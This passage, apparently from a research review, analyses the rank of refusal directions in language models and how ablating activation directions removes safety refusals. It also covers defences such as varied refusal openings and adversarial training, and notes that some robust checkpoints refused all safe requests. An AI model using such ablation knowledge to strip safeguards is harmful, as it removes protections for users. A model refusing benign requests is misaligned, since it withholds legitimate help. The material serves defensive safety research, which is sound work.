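At layer 7, steps on refusals moved activations towards refusal on average, and steps on the other replies moved them away. The changes from refusal steps had about the same stable rank as the differences between harmful and harmless activations. However, the leading component of these changes had an average cosine of only 0.56 with the refusal direction.

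The remaining components matched less well. At layer 15, the refusal subspace overlapped more with the subspace from refusal steps than with those from the other replies. At layer 7, where ablating the refusal direction works best, the overlap was lower and depended more on the dataset than on the type of reply. The first-word explanation therefore accounts better for the shared direction than for the variation around it.

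These steps also started from the finished model, in which moving activations along the refusal direction already makes a refusal more likely. A step that raises the probability of a refusal's first word should therefore move activations along that direction, however the direction originally arose.

Labunets provides more direct evidence about training by comparing the base model with four later checkpoints: one after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference training and two after reinforcement learning. The base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, and ablation had almost no effect on it. All four later checkpoints refused nearly every prompt, and their refusal directions were similar. This suggests that a working refusal direction appears by the end of supervised fine-tuning, although the checkpoints differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

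The checkpoints are also evidence against a simple link between rank and robustness. Ablating one direction had a much smaller effect after supervised fine-tuning than after the later stages, but stable rank was about the same across layers in all four versions.

### Varying the opening words

Labunets next built nine sets of 80 harmful prompts that the unchanged OLMo model refused. The number of different words that began the dataset's own refusals of these prompts ranged from 1 to 16 across the sets. Sets with more opening words had a higher stable rank in the middle and late layers, and ablating one direction reduced refusals slightly less.

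This experiment can't show that varied training produces a higher rank, because the weights stayed the same. Selecting prompts by the first word of the dataset's reply may also select more varied requests, which could raise the rank by themselves. The model's own openings were much less varied than the dataset's.

A fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem by using the same 40 harmless chemistry questions throughout. Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, spread as evenly as possible across the questions. The lemma gives stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3 for the first words. To compare the copies at similar refusal rates, Labunets used each copy's first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions.

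Copies trained with more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablating one direction reduced their refusals less. This is the best evidence for the explanation because the experiment changes the training refusals directly.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The effect of ablation varied during training, and it peaked at 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. With 40 questions, the difference is only seven refusals, which could be due to chance. The copies also needed different numbers of training steps to reach 60%, so they had the same refusal rate but different amounts of training. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds and more questions would show how reliable the trend is.

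It is also unclear why the stable rank rose. If each row is a shared shift r plus scatter spread over many directions, then as long as the shared shift remains the largest component,

stable rank ≈ 1 + (average squared size of the scatter)/|r|²

With a shift of length 10 and scatter with an average squared size of 100, the stable rank is 2. If the shift shrinks to length 5 and the scatter stays the same, the stable rank rises to 5. A higher stable rank could therefore mean that refusal uses more directions or only that the shared signal is weaker. Labunets acknowledges that stable rank does not measure the strength of the refusal signal. Reporting the length of the shared shift for each copy would help distinguish these explanations.

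The experiments have other important limits:

- They cover one small model family, with English prompts and small samples.
- Labunets estimated each direction from the same prompts used to test its ablation, so the results don't show whether the direction works on new prompts.
- A linear map that relates gradients at the last layer to those at layer 7 was fitted and evaluated on the same 80 examples. With 20 dimensions, it reproduced about 65% of the squared size, but a map of that size would reproduce about 25% even for unrelated random data.
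- The derivation covers only supervised training on the first token, not preference training or reinforcement learning.

Most importantly, Labunets did not test ablating several directions at once. If more varied openings spread refusal over three directions, ablating all three might remove refusal as well as ablating one did before the openings were varied. Labunets thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

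### Other ways of training refusal

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) made a larger change to the opening of refusals in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. They trained three models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse and explain why. The first words would therefore depend on the request. After one direction was ablated, the original models refused 14 to 21% of harmful requests, while the retrained ones refused 91 to 97%.

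This fits the first-word explanation, but Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure rank. The refusal comes later in the reply, so a direction estimated before the reply begins may miss it. The language model that scored the replies classified them as safe or unsafe, so a reply that gave the harmless overview and never refused could have counted as a refusal.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova et al., 2025) compares the standard Llama-2-7B chat model with two versions given further adversarial training, which uses perturbations to make the task harder. One version received the perturbations in its token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input) and the other in its activations at layer 4. The table shows the results of SVD on 100 differences between harmful and harmless prompts. The stable rank is the reciprocal of the first component's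 share.

| Training | First component's share | Stable rank | Refusal after ablating the model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49% | 2.0 | 20% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 44% | 2.3 | 38% |
| Perturbed activations | 54% | 1.9 | 17% |

The model with the highest stable rank kept the most refusals, as Labunets's account would predict. But there are only three models, and the confidence intervals for 20% and 17% overlap.

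Abbas and colleagues also found that, in all three models, the direction from the model with perturbed activations suppressed refusal more than the other directions did. The 38% in the table is therefore partly due to a poor choice of direction. Labunets's comparison could have the same problem, since varied openings might make the refusal direction harder to estimate without making refusal depend on more directions.

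Training can also change which direction a model uses. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models in three ways: on example replies, on replies preceded by safety reasoning, and on preferences between replies. The refusal directions differed between methods, and the reasoning method's direction differed most from the others in all three models. That method's replies start with reasoning instead of a refusal, which may explain part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues compare the directions' angles and lengths, which do not measure the rank.

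The variety of harmful requests in the training data may also affect the rank, since Pan and colleagues linked smaller components of the shift caused by safety fine-tuning to particular kinds of jailbreak.

### The same rank with different robustness

Nakamura's small artificial network learned to give a "safe" output of 0 for certain inputs. In this network, a penalty spreads the effect of safety training over more dimensions. The two versions compared earlier had penalty strengths of 5 and 50, and the full results also include other strengths and a version with no penalty.

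The table gives the effective rank at 95% as a fraction of the network's 128 dimensions. The last three columns show how often the network gave the safe output after ablation of the largest components, averaged over three training runs.

| Penalty strength | Effective rank | No ablation | 40 components ablated | 80 components ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
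| 5 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Rank alone does not determine how robust the safe behaviour is. Robustness rises with rank in the first three rows, but in the last three the rank stays at 0.40 while the rate of safe outputs after 40 ablations falls from 100% to 10%. A strong penalty also made the network less safe before any ablation. Nakamura concludes that effective rank is useful for diagnosis but should not be a training target.

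A network that has lost most of its information would look perfectly safe if it always output 0 and unsafe if it always output 1, so the table can't show which version learned the safety rule more robustly.

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, found a similar mismatch in Mistral-7B. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with training against prompts continually updated to get around refusals. Across the checkpoints, effective rank stayed between 1.23 and 1.27, while the success rate of a fixed set of attack prompts ranged from 0 to 64%.

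This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each row of the matrix is an average difference between harmful and safe prompts at one layer and position. Averaging removes the variation between requests, so the matrix could miss a change in how many directions individual refusals use. The most resistant checkpoints also refused every prompt in a test set of safe requests, so their resistance came with a loss of usefulness.

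### What a rank can say about robustness

Rank limits how much of a difference matrix can be removed by ablating a given number of directions. Ablating one direction removes at most 1/(stable rank) of the matrix's total squared size, which is 80% for a stable rank of 1.25 and 25% for a stable rank of 4. If the effective rank at 95% is 12, ablating 12 suitable directions removes at least 95% of the total squared size.

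These limits apply to the size of the differences, not to their effect on refusal. Ablating one direction could stop a model with a stable rank of 10 from refusing if refusal depended on that direction alone. A model with a stable rank near 1 could keep refusing after one direction was ablated if a small remaining component was enough to trigger refusal by itself.

A low rank is therefore a reason to test whether ablating a few directions stops refusal, but finding a high rank is not evidence that the model would still refuse after that ablation. For Labunets's fine-tuned copies, the most useful next test would be to ablate more and more directions, estimated from separate prompts, and compare how quickly refusal falls with 1 opening and with 16.
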